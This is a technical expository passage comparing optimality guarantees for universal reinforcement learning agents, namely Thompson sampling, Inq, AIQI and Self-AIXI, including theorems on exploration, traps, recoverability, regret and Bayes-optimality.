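The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow one policy forever, but it can't do this to a Thompson sampler. With ε = 0.01, the sampler draws an environment other than the punishing one about once in 100 draws, and the optimal policy for many of these environments departs from the original policy. If the agent departs and then receives a reward above zero, it can rule out the punishing environment.

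Thompson sampling is provably asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones, and for any discount function.

### Why the draws become good

The proof has to show that a randomly drawn environment ρ is, in the long run, almost as good a guide as the true environment μ. The weights of all environments converge, and the weight of μ stays above zero. So from some step on, the weights hardly change, and a finite set of environments carries nearly all of the weight. Let w be the lowest weight that any environment in this set has from that step on.

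Like any Bayesian agent, a Thompson sampler learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. Nearly all the environments it might draw therefore agree with μ about what will happen if it keeps using Thompson sampling. In AIXI's case, environments can agree with μ in this way and still be wrong about plans AIXI never follows. But a Thompson sampler follows the best policy for each environment in the finite set with some probability, so the agreement covers those policies too.

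That probability is at least w². One factor of w would be enough at the moment of a draw, but the next horizon may run past the following draw, and the agent then has to pick the same environment twice. So if ρ and μ differ by D on the results of one of these policies, they differ by at least w²D on the results of the agent's actual behaviour. For example, if w is 0.1 and they differ by at most 0.0001 on the actual behaviour, they differ by at most 0.01 on each of the policies.

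The best policy for μ has nearly the same value in ρ as in μ. The best policy for ρ, which the agent is following, does at least as well in ρ, and it has nearly the same value in μ as in ρ. If each of the two approximations is off by at most 0.01, the agent's value in μ is within 0.02 of the best possible. This holds with probability approaching 1, which gives optimality in probability and, equivalently, in mean.

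### Committed for one step too long

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. The counterexample uses geometric discounting and two actions, α and β. In the environment ν∞, the agent receives a reward of 1/2 at every step as long as it keeps taking β. Taking α gives no reward and moves the agent to a state where β also gives no reward but takes it back. Taking α again instead delays its return by at least one more step without reward. The environment νₖ is identical until step k, after which taking α twice in a row lets the agent reach a higher reward.

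Suppose that ν∞ is the true environment. There are always environments that the agent hasn't tested since they changed, so with probability 1 it keeps drawing them, and each time it takes α twice. After the first α it would do best to turn back, but it has committed to the drawn policy for a whole horizon and is certain to take the second. Its shortfall after the first α is therefore at least γ(1 − γ)/2, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9. These shortfalls become less and less probable but never stop occurring, so the agent is optimal in mean but not strongly optimal.

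In their 2016 paper, Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean but left open whether it is weakly optimal. Neither property implies the other. But later papers, including the review of such agents by Cohen and colleagues, list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal and cite the 2016 paper as the source.

Thompson sampling can also come very close to Bayes-optimality. AIXI's class contains the mixture ξ, so one can give ξ a prior weight of 0.99. This weight never changes, because ξ assigns every percept the same probability as the full mixture, which is still ξ. The agent then follows AIXI's policy in 99 of 100 draws, and the remaining draws keep it exploring. Raising the weight further can bring its expected reward under the prior, and so its Legg-Hutter intelligence, arbitrarily close to AIXI's.

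### How a randomised agent can be strongly optimal

The counterexample suggests that an agent should never commit to continued exploration. A deterministic agent can't avoid committing, but one that decides at random at every step whether to continue exploring has a value close to the optimum even in the middle of a test, because it will probably stop exploring.

To become optimal in the limit, an agent's chance of exploring has to go to zero. If the agent follows a fixed schedule, the chance also has to fall slowly enough that runs of exploratory steps of every length keep occurring. Suppose the agent explores at step t with probability pₜ, independently of its other choices. Then runs of m exploratory steps keep occurring forever only if the sum of pₜ^m over all t is infinite.

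| Chance of exploring at step t | At step 1,000,000 | Longest runs that recur forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0.000001 | 1 step |
| 1/√t | 0.001 | 2 steps |
| t^(−1/6) | 0.1 | 6 steps |
| 1/ln t | 0.07 | every length |

In their 2019 paper on strong optimality, Cohen and colleagues give exploring with probability 1/t as an example of exploration that fades but never ends. As the table shows, this wouldn't be enough when getting a reward takes two unusual actions in a row. Their own agent, Inq (for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner"), instead explores with a probability that depends on how much it still expects to learn.

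Inq considers expeditions of every length. An m-step expedition is the plan that maximises expected information gain over m steps. At each step, Inq may start an expedition or take the next action of one that could have started up to m − 1 steps earlier. It chooses each option with probability equal to the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and a constant times the expedition's expected information gain. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The first number is a cap that keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. For a three-step expedition the cap is 1/36, and Inq must choose the expedition separately at each step, so the chance of choosing it all the way through is at most about 1 in 47,000. According to the paper, this may seem inefficient, but the value of an agent locked into long expeditions would "plummet infinitely often".

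The proof that Inq's exploration fades relies on the total information it can expect to gain being finite, which holds if the prior's entropy is finite. Let p be the probability that Inq takes the next step of some m-step expedition. Inq completes the expedition with probability at least p^m, and the information it expects from doing so is at least proportional to p. Each opportunity therefore yields an expected amount of information at least proportional to p^(m+1). Since the total is finite, p must go to zero. For example, if the entropy is 5, the true environment has weight 0.01 and the constant of proportionality is 1, then p for a three-step expedition is 0.01 or more on at most 150 billion steps, on average.

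Since p is tied to the information gain, a vanishing p also means that even the most informative expedition would yield almost no new information. Inq's predictions then become accurate for every plan of m steps, including plans it doesn't follow, whereas AIXI lacks this accuracy. Inq explores as long as there is something to learn and can stop once there isn't, so it doesn't have to repeat runs of every length forever.

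The theorem holds for all computable environments, including random ones, if the effective horizon is bounded, as it is with geometric discounting. Inq's predictions converge for every fixed number of steps, but a growing horizon would require accurate predictions over longer and longer stretches, and these might not converge in time. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly optimal in this class.

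Inq uses a slightly steeper prior than AIXI, with weights proportional to 2^(−(1+δ)K(ν)) for some small positive δ, to keep the prior's entropy finite. Like every asymptotically optimal agent for this class, Inq is incomputable, though a version for a finite class would be computable.

They tested an approximate version in grid worlds where a single cell gave a reward with probability 0.75, and averaged the results over 50 runs. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling. They attribute this to the agents planning only six steps ahead. When Thompson sampling drew an environment with the reward farther away than that, it moved at random, while the other two always had a reason to visit new cells. The test is therefore better evidence about the effects of short planning than about the theorems.

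### Predicting returns instead of the world

All the agents so far plan with models of their environment. Most reinforcement learning in practice is model-free, meaning the agent learns directly how much reward each action tends to bring. Kim and Lee proved a guarantee for a model-free agent, AIQI ("Universal AI with Q-Induction").

AIQI predicts its own return, the discounted reward over the next H steps, for each action it could take now. It rounds returns down to one of M levels and predicts them with a Bayesian mixture of predictors. It acts at random with a fixed probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return.

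The agent learns the return from step t only H steps later, so it can't use that return to predict the one from step t + 1. AIQI therefore uses N separate mixtures, where N is at least H. If H is 3 and N is 5, for example, one mixture predicts the returns from steps 1, 6, 11 and so on. By step 6, the rewards of steps 1 to 3 are known, so the mixture can use the return from step 1 to predict the return from step 6.

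AIQI never stops taking random actions, so it can't be strongly optimal in the exact sense. Kim and Lee instead prove that it is strongly ε-optimal, meaning that with probability 1 its long-run shortfall is at most ε. The result holds for any ε above zero, with parameters chosen to suit that ε. The table shows what the theorem requires at ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of a random action, τ | at most 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 |
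| Levels of return, M | at least 2,000 |
| Steps in a return, H | 149 |
| Number of mixtures, N | at least 226 |

The proof first shows that AIQI's predicted returns become accurate along its own history. Its action is then nearly the best one, given how it will behave afterwards. This isn't enough to prove optimality, since an agent might be right to avoid a good first step if it would choose badly at the second. But because AIQI sometimes acts at random, it follows every possible path with some positive probability, so its predictions also become accurate on paths it rarely takes, up to N − H steps ahead.

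With the values in the table, each choice over the next 78 steps eventually loses at most 0.003, plus a prediction error that goes to zero. The discounted sum of the 0.003 losses is at most 0.06. Later steps add less than 0.02, which leaves 0.02 for the prediction errors.

This guarantee also has no useful time limit. If there are two actions, a particular sequence of 78 actions may have a probability of only about 10^(−281), and the proof requires the prediction error to fall to a similar size.

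The result also qualifies a remark in the 2020 review by Cohen and colleagues that simple random exploration is asymptotically optimal only in a much more restricted set of environments. The remark still holds for exact optimality, but if a small permanent loss is acceptable, random actions at a fixed rate are enough in general environments, because runs of every length then recur at a constant rate.

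### The grain of truth

AIQI's theorem has one large condition, that every mixture contains the true predictor, which gives the actual probabilities of the returns when AIQI acts in the true environment. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, a term that goes back to 1993 work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

The matching condition is easy to meet for AIXI, because the true environment only has to be computable. For AIQI the condition is circular, because its mixtures have to contain a correct prediction of its returns, and those returns depend on its future actions, which depend on the mixtures. Including all computable predictors may not solve this, because an agent that averages over all of them is not itself computable.

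Kim and Lee use a known solution, the reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that may themselves consult the device. It avoids paradoxes by answering at random when either fixed answer would make itself false. If the mixtures contain every predictor that a program with such an oracle can estimate, and the environment is also of this type, then AIQI's own behaviour falls inside the class. The agent must also break ties at random. The condition is therefore consistent, but no real computer could meet it in this way.

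The same construction helps when the environment contains other learners. If several AIQI agents interact and each has a grain of truth about its environment, including the other agents, their policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which the value of each agent's policy is within ε of the value of its best response to the others.

### Good only on its own history

AIQI is not self-optimizing, so it can fail when another policy has produced the history. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, the agent acts in short episodes and receives a reward only at the end of each one. In a two-step version, taking action 1 twice gives a reward of 1. Taking action 1 and then anything else gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.3.

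Suppose that AIQI has observed an old policy that, after starting with 1, takes 1 again only 15% of the time. Starting with 1 has returned 0.15 on average, and starting with anything else has returned 0.3. AIQI therefore avoids starting with 1, even though it could take 1 twice itself, because it has learned the value of each first action when the old policy chooses the next one. An agent that plans with a model of the environment would see that taking 1 twice gives the highest return. In this respect AIQI is the opposite of AIXI, which is self-optimizing wherever any policy is, but is not asymptotically optimal.

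### The repair of Self-AIXI

AIQI grew out of Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI keeps a mixture of environments and a mixture of policies, and uses the policy mixture to predict its own future actions. It estimates how much reward each action would lead to if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate, so it never has to search through plans.

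Catt and colleagues offered a proof that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal. Cole Wyeth objected in a July 2025 blog post, *Unbounded embedded agency*, that the proof relies on unjustified assumptions. The ones that Kim and Lee set out to remove include "off-policy sensibility". The objection concerns the agent's predictions about actions it never takes, which are the weak spot of every agent in AIXI's family.

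Kim and Lee repair Self-AIXI by making it act at random with a fixed probability τ, and leave the rest of its design unchanged. Every short sequence of actions then has a positive probability, so accurate predictions of the agent's own behaviour become accurate predictions for the alternatives too. The proof for AIQI then applies almost word for word. The repaired agent is strongly optimal up to an ε that depends on τ, provided that its mixture of policies contains the policy it follows, which is again a grain of truth. The proof does not cover the original Self-AIXI, which doesn't explore.

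### Guarantees and conditions

| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee | Environments | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst agent (Lattimore and Hutter) | random bursts of log t steps, started with probability 1/t | weak | all deterministic computable | geometric discounting |
| BayesExp (Lattimore) | the most informative policy for one horizon, if it promises enough information | weak | all computable | horizon grows more slowly than t; prior of finite entropy |
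| Optimistic agent (Sunehag and Hutter) | plans for the most promising environment left | exactly optimal from some step on | finite deterministic class | geometric discounting |
| Optimistic agent, random environments | the same, but drops improbable environments | within any ε, with a probability set in advance | finite or compact class | geometric discounting |
| Thompson sampling (Leike and colleagues) | plans for a randomly drawn environment for one horizon | in mean, but not strong | any countable class | none on discounting |
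| Inq (Cohen and colleagues) | expeditions, each step chosen by chance in line with the expected information | strong | all computable | bounded horizon; prior of finite entropy |
| AIQI (Kim and Lee) | random actions at a fixed rate | strong up to ε | any class for which it has a grain of truth | discounting at least as fast as geometric |
| Self-AIXI with exploration (Kim and Lee) | random actions at a fixed rate | strong up to an ε that depends on the rate | any countable class | geometric discounting; its own policy is in its mixture |

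## Whether asymptotic optimality is worth having

Asymptotic optimality is the only standard discussed so far that AIXI fails and other agents meet, but this counts against AIXI only if the property is worth having. In 2015, Leike and Hutter identified weak asymptotic optimality as the only notion on their list that was both possible and nontrivial. But they doubted that it is a good criterion, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap and otherwise has to explore excessively.

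### Optimal inside a trap

A policy's shortfall is the gap between its value and the best value still attainable after the actual history. Suppose a robot earns 0.9 per step until it wrecks its motor, and then earns 0 forever whatever it does. The best attainable value is then also 0, so the robot's shortfall is 0 from the next step on, and it counts as optimal in the limit. Leike and colleagues conclude that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps.

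One defense of the criterion is that some traps are unavoidable, as when an agent's first action decides between heaven and hell. Measuring the shortfall from the agent's present position leaves out the effects of such bad luck. But it also leaves out the effects of avoidable disasters, so the robot's shortfall is 0 even if it wrecked its motor after a hundred clear warnings.

### An agent that has to try everything

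An asymptotically optimal agent can't simply be careful, either. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under certain conditions, it eventually brings about every event that it keeps having a chance to bring about, including its own destruction. Their theorem for strongly optimal agents has three premises:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.
- The true environment has no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not approach 1.
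- The event stays accessible. Some situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring, and some computable policy, followed for k steps from that situation, causes the event with a probability above a fixed ε.

The event then happens with probability 1.

Suppose a robot keeps passing a lever and has pulled it three times without any great effect. Some computable environment matches the true one until the fourth pull, which brings a reward of 1 forever. The robot's history fits both environments equally well, and in the second one the best value is 1 whenever the robot stands at the lever. If the robot never pulls the lever again, it gets only what the true environment offers, say a value of at most 0.9. It then falls short of the second environment's best value by at least 0.1 each time it passes the lever, which a strongly optimal agent can do only finitely often. So a strongly optimal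 robot pulls a fourth time. An agent that randomises can close the gap only by making another pull likely, so it eventually pulls too. The same argument applies to every later pull, so the robot pulls the lever infinitely often.

The argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. If the robot carries out the first nine steps of a ten-step plan infinitely often, it also has the chance to take the tenth step infinitely often, and that step might lead to heaven.

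Suppose that each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. Its chance of surviving is about 37% for 100 pulls, about 0.004% for 1,000, and 0 for infinitely many. Cohen and colleagues prove the same result for weakly optimal agents in situations that recur in a positive share of all steps.

### Which premises carry the weight

The theorem needs the "no heaven" premise because an agent whose value is already close to 1 loses almost nothing by leaving the lever alone. The premise is fairly mild, since the environment may give a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill nearly the whole effective horizon. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even in environments where heaven is accessible.

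It matters that the probability ε is fixed. If the n-th pull destroyed the robot with probability 1/(n + 1)², the robot would have an even chance of surviving infinitely many pulls. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the probability of destruction eventually falls below any fixed ε, and destruction then counts as inaccessible even though every pull could destroy the robot.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if destruction has become inaccessible to it. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the power to destroy itself. But they argue that a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great deal of ordinary ability to lose this power, since people can destroy themselves even with a pen. The definition also covers a robot that has moved away from a cliff permanently without losing anything it needed. So the theorem shows that a strongly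 optimal agent can't survive a persistent danger forever, but it doesn't settle whether powerful agents always face such dangers, which is a judgement about the world.

The first premise is the easiest to challenge because it requires success in every computable environment. Michael Cohen started a discussion of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, under the title *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One commenter objected that "every environment" includes universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, and argued that since we know they won't, we can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen agreed that a best policy for the true environment exists and that one could follow it, but replied that we also face more realistic kinds of uncertainty, under which we must either forgo knowledge, and perhaps good policies with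 it, or destroy ourselves.

The commenter is right that the recklessness comes from an environment nobody takes seriously. Without it, the robot wouldn't have to pull the lever for the thousandth time. But an agent can ignore that environment only if its designer leaves it out of the class or lets the agent weigh it by its probability, and someone then has to choose the class or the probabilities.

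### No deadline

Asymptotic optimality also puts no limit on how badly an agent may do before it improves. An agent that is strongly optimal under geometric discounting, such as Inq, remains so if it is made to do nothing for the first 1,000 steps and then start from scratch, because Inq can learn whatever computable environment it faces after the idle period. With γ = 0.95, though, the rewards after step 1,000 carry less than 10^(−22) of the total weight the agent assigned at the start, so it does nothing during the period that matters almost entirely by its own discounting.

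Leike and colleagues see a conflict between discounting, which gives the most weight to the present, and asymptotic optimality, which concerns only the distant future. They would prefer guarantees for finite times, which would probably need further assumptions about the environment.

### Environments where mistakes can be repaired

One reply to these objections is to limit the claim to cases where the true environment lets an agent repair its mistakes. In those cases, a late start and a few disasters lose the agent only a vanishing share of the total reward. Leike and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect about an agent's regret over m steps. This regret is undiscounted and counted from the first step, so an agent that ruins itself early keeps adding to it.

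They call an environment ν recoverable if

the largest difference, over all policies π, between E*[V*(ν | h)] and E^π[V*(ν | h)] goes to 0 as t grows.

Here h is the history of the first t − 1 steps. The optimal policy for ν produces h in the first expectation, and π produces it in the second. The condition compares an agent that has behaved perfectly before step t with one that has behaved as badly as possible. If both behave perfectly from step t on, their prospects must be almost the same when t is large.

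The theorem shows that a policy has sublinear regret if it is asymptotically optimal in mean, the true environment is recoverable, and the discount weights meet three conditions. Sublinear regret means that the regret over m steps, divided by m, goes to zero, so the policy's average reward approaches the best possible.

The proof combines two approximations. Because the environment is recoverable, the agent's past has hardly reduced the value it can still reach. Because the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, it nearly reaches this value. So there is a step t₀ after which no rival's expected discounted rewards exceed the agent's by more than ε, whichever step one starts counting from. A lemma then converts discounted rewards into plain sums and bounds the regret over m steps by

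t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) × H,

where H is the effective horizon at step m. The first term allows the agent to lose everything before t₀, and the last term is needed because a discounted comparison that starts shortly before step m also counts rewards after it. Divided by m, the first term vanishes, the second approaches ε, and the third vanishes if the horizon grows more slowly than m.

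### A discount between two extremes

The three conditions on the discount weights are that they are always positive, they never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. An agent that gives some steps no weight, or much less than the steps around them, may lose a lot of reward at those steps. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, the agent may repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

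Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but it makes recoverability very demanding. Suppose there are two rooms, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with none, and walking between them takes one step without reward. An agent in the wrong room loses only the reward for that one step. But under geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, the step has 5% of the remaining weight at every age, so the loss never shrinks and the environment isn't recoverable. A recoverable environment would have to let the agent return faster and faster over time.

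| Weights | Cost of the lost step at step 100 | At step 10,000 | Are the two rooms recoverable? | Horizon at step 1,000,000, for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95^t | 0.05 | 0.05 | no | 90 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 0.05 | about 0.005 | yes | about 9,200 |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | about 0.01 | about 0.0001 | yes | 99 million |

The weights e^(−√t)/√t in the middle row satisfy both requirements. The horizon grows without limit, so any repair that takes a bounded time on average eventually takes up only a small fraction of the horizon, but the horizon grows only like √t. Leike and colleagues note that with a growing horizon, every weakly communicating environment with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent can't observe the state directly. If t₀ is 10,000 and ε is 0.01, the bound on the regret over a million steps is about 29,300, or 3% of the steps. With the weights in the last row,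 the third term alone exceeds a million, so the bound is useless.

A fixed horizon can also make regret grow linearly, even when the policy is optimal for the agent's discounting. Suppose the agent starts in a room that gives a reward of 1/2 per step. A room that gives 1 per step is 20 steps away, with no reward on the way. At γ = 0.95 the walk has a value of about 0.36, less than the 1/2 for staying, so even an agent that knows all this stays and loses 1/2 per step forever compared with an agent that walks. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, the informed agent sets out around step 227 and loses about 113 units of reward in total.

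This choice of discounting excludes Inq and AIQI, whose guarantees require a bounded horizon. It still allows Thompson sampling, which has the optimality in mean that the regret theorem requires.

### What the reply achieves

A Thompson sampler has sublinear regret whenever the true environment is recoverable, even if its prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, including those with traps. AIXI has no such guarantee, because with a dogmatic prior its regret can be linear even in a simple bandit, which is recoverable under any discounting.

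However, the theorem gives no rate. A regret of m/ln m is sublinear, but over a million steps it is about 72,000 units of reward. Asymptotic optimality also isn't necessary for sublinear regret. The earlier policy that pulls the bad arm at every power of two has only logarithmic regret, though it isn't optimal in mean. Someone who mainly cares about average reward could therefore aim for low regret directly.

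The more serious difficulty is that the agent doesn't know whether its world is recoverable, and it explores the same way even if it isn't. Cohen and colleagues raise this objection to the common assumption in reinforcement learning that environments are ergodic, meaning that every mistake is reversible. An algorithm that assumes Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another distribution, but one that assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically because it doesn't account for mistakes it can't undo.

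### The case for declining to explore

If exploring everything is so dangerous, perhaps AIXI is right to stop. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI may decide further exploration isn't worth the risk, and given their theorem, they find that "this seems like reasonable behavior". One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might constantly be missing out on something wonderful.

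A Bayesian calculation supports the child. Suppose an ordinary life has value 1/2, and a jump leads to value 1 with probability one in a million and to value 0 otherwise. Jumping lowers the expected value by almost 1/2. An asymptotically optimal agent must still jump eventually, because some computable environment rewards jumping, however improbable that environment is.

In the Alignment Forum discussion, a reader quoted the remark about AIXI and asked why the paper didn't recommend Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. Cohen agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one. But he saw no reason to say it does so correctly, because how much it explores depends entirely on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

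Another commenter asked for a guarantee weaker than asymptotic optimality that doesn't reduce to maximising expected utility, but decided one was hard to find. Requiring a strategy to do well over a distribution of environments, as well as in the true one, leads back to expected utility. This is probably the best argument for the Bayesian standard. Anyone who thinks the robot should leave the lever alone is already weighing environments by how likely they are.

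### The price of the last few percent

The two standards recommend opposite behaviour in the earlier example, where a known arm gives slightly less than 1 and only one of many other arms gives 1. Leike and colleagues compare the losses under geometric discounting when the known arm gives 1 − ε, with ε below (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), and each of the n other arms is equally likely to be the best.

The Bayes-optimal agent pulls the known arm forever and loses εn over n steps. A Thompson sampler tries about n/2 of the other arms before it finds the right one, and loses about n/2. For n = 100, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 5 and the Thompson sampler loses about 50.

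This comparison understates Thompson sampling's loss, because it assumes a new draw at every step. The version that Leike and colleagues prove asymptotically optimal keeps each draw for a whole effective horizon. If that horizon is 22 steps, which covers 90% of the weight at γ = 0.9, the agent tries only about five arms in 100 steps and loses about 97.

Over a longer time the result reverses. A Thompson sampler that makes a new draw at every step stops losing once it has found the best arm, while the Bayesian agent keeps losing 0.05 per step. Their total losses are equal after about 1,000 steps, and after that the Thompson sampler is ahead. But at γ = 0.9 the rewards after step 1,000 carry about 10^(−46) of the initial weight, so an agent that really discounts at this rate has no reason to accept the early losses. If its designers care about the distant future, they have given it the wrong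 discount function, and the Bayes-optimal agent is maximising something they don't want.

### The same standard with a bad prior

The bandit comparison favours the Bayesian agent because its prior is accurate, since the n possibilities are equally likely and there are no others. With a dogmatic prior, an agent can be Bayes-optimal while forever pulling an arm that gives a reward of 0.02 when another gives 1. The same calculation that kept the child from jumping keeps this agent from exploring. Both expect a disaster, so neither tests whether it would happen.

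The child had evidence of the danger from seeing things fall, whereas the dogmatic agent has no observation that distinguishes punishment from reward on the other arm. But Bayes-optimality is defined relative to a given prior, so it doesn't distinguish the two refusals on this basis. We have to judge the priors themselves to say that one refusal is sensible and the other isn't.

Rohin Shah, the editor of the Alignment Newsletter, suggested a middle course in the forum discussion. An agent that has learned a good model of its world can explore where it is unsure of the reward but confident that nothing irreversible will happen. People try new foods this way, unsure whether they will like them but quite sure the food won't kill them. This is sensible caution, but it gives up asymptotic optimality, because in some computable environment the highest rewards can be reached only through an action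 the agent avoids as too dangerous. It also depends on the agent's model being right about which mistakes are irreversible.

Cohen advised leaving exploration to "a person or some trusted entity", and the agent Mentee, from the paper by Cohen and colleagues, does this. It normally acts as a Bayesian agent would, but sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. If the horizon is bounded, Mentee's performance in the limit at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. The mentor need not be an expert. In a small test environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. This guarantee is more modest than asymptotic optimality, and Mentee's safety depends on the mentor avoiding traps.

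### From every environment to the mixture

Kim and Lee (2026) also connect the two standards by proving that a policy that is strongly ε-optimal in every environment of a class is eventually ε-optimal in the mixture. Their lemma holds when each environment's probabilities always add up to 1 and the prior gives every environment a positive weight.

The proof starts from linearity. After a history h, no policy can do better in the mixture than the weighted average of the best values in the single environments. A policy's shortfall in the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of its shortfalls in those environments, with the updated weights:

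S(π, ξ | h) ≤ the sum over all ν of w(ν | h) S(π, ν | h)

With probability 1, the updated weights converge, and some finite set of environments ends up with, say, 99.9% of the total. The policy's guarantee for any environment with positive weight in the limit applies to the actual history, so its shortfall there eventually stays below ε + 0.001. The environments outside the finite set eventually have a combined weight of at most 0.002, and no shortfall exceeds 1, so the weighted sum of shortfalls is eventually at most ε + 0.003. The same argument works with any smaller margin in place of 0.001.

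So an agent that satisfies the stricter standard everywhere eventually becomes nearly Bayes-optimal for all such priors, including dogmatic ones. By then, either it has survived the forbidden action, which refutes the threat of eternal punishment, or it is already being punished and can lose nothing more. The Bayesian objection concerns what the agent risks before then, so the lemma doesn't answer it.

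The converse fails, as Orseau's theorem about AIXI showed. A shortfall of zero in the mixture only means that no other policy has a higher weighted average, so the agent can still do badly forever in an environment it considers unlikely.
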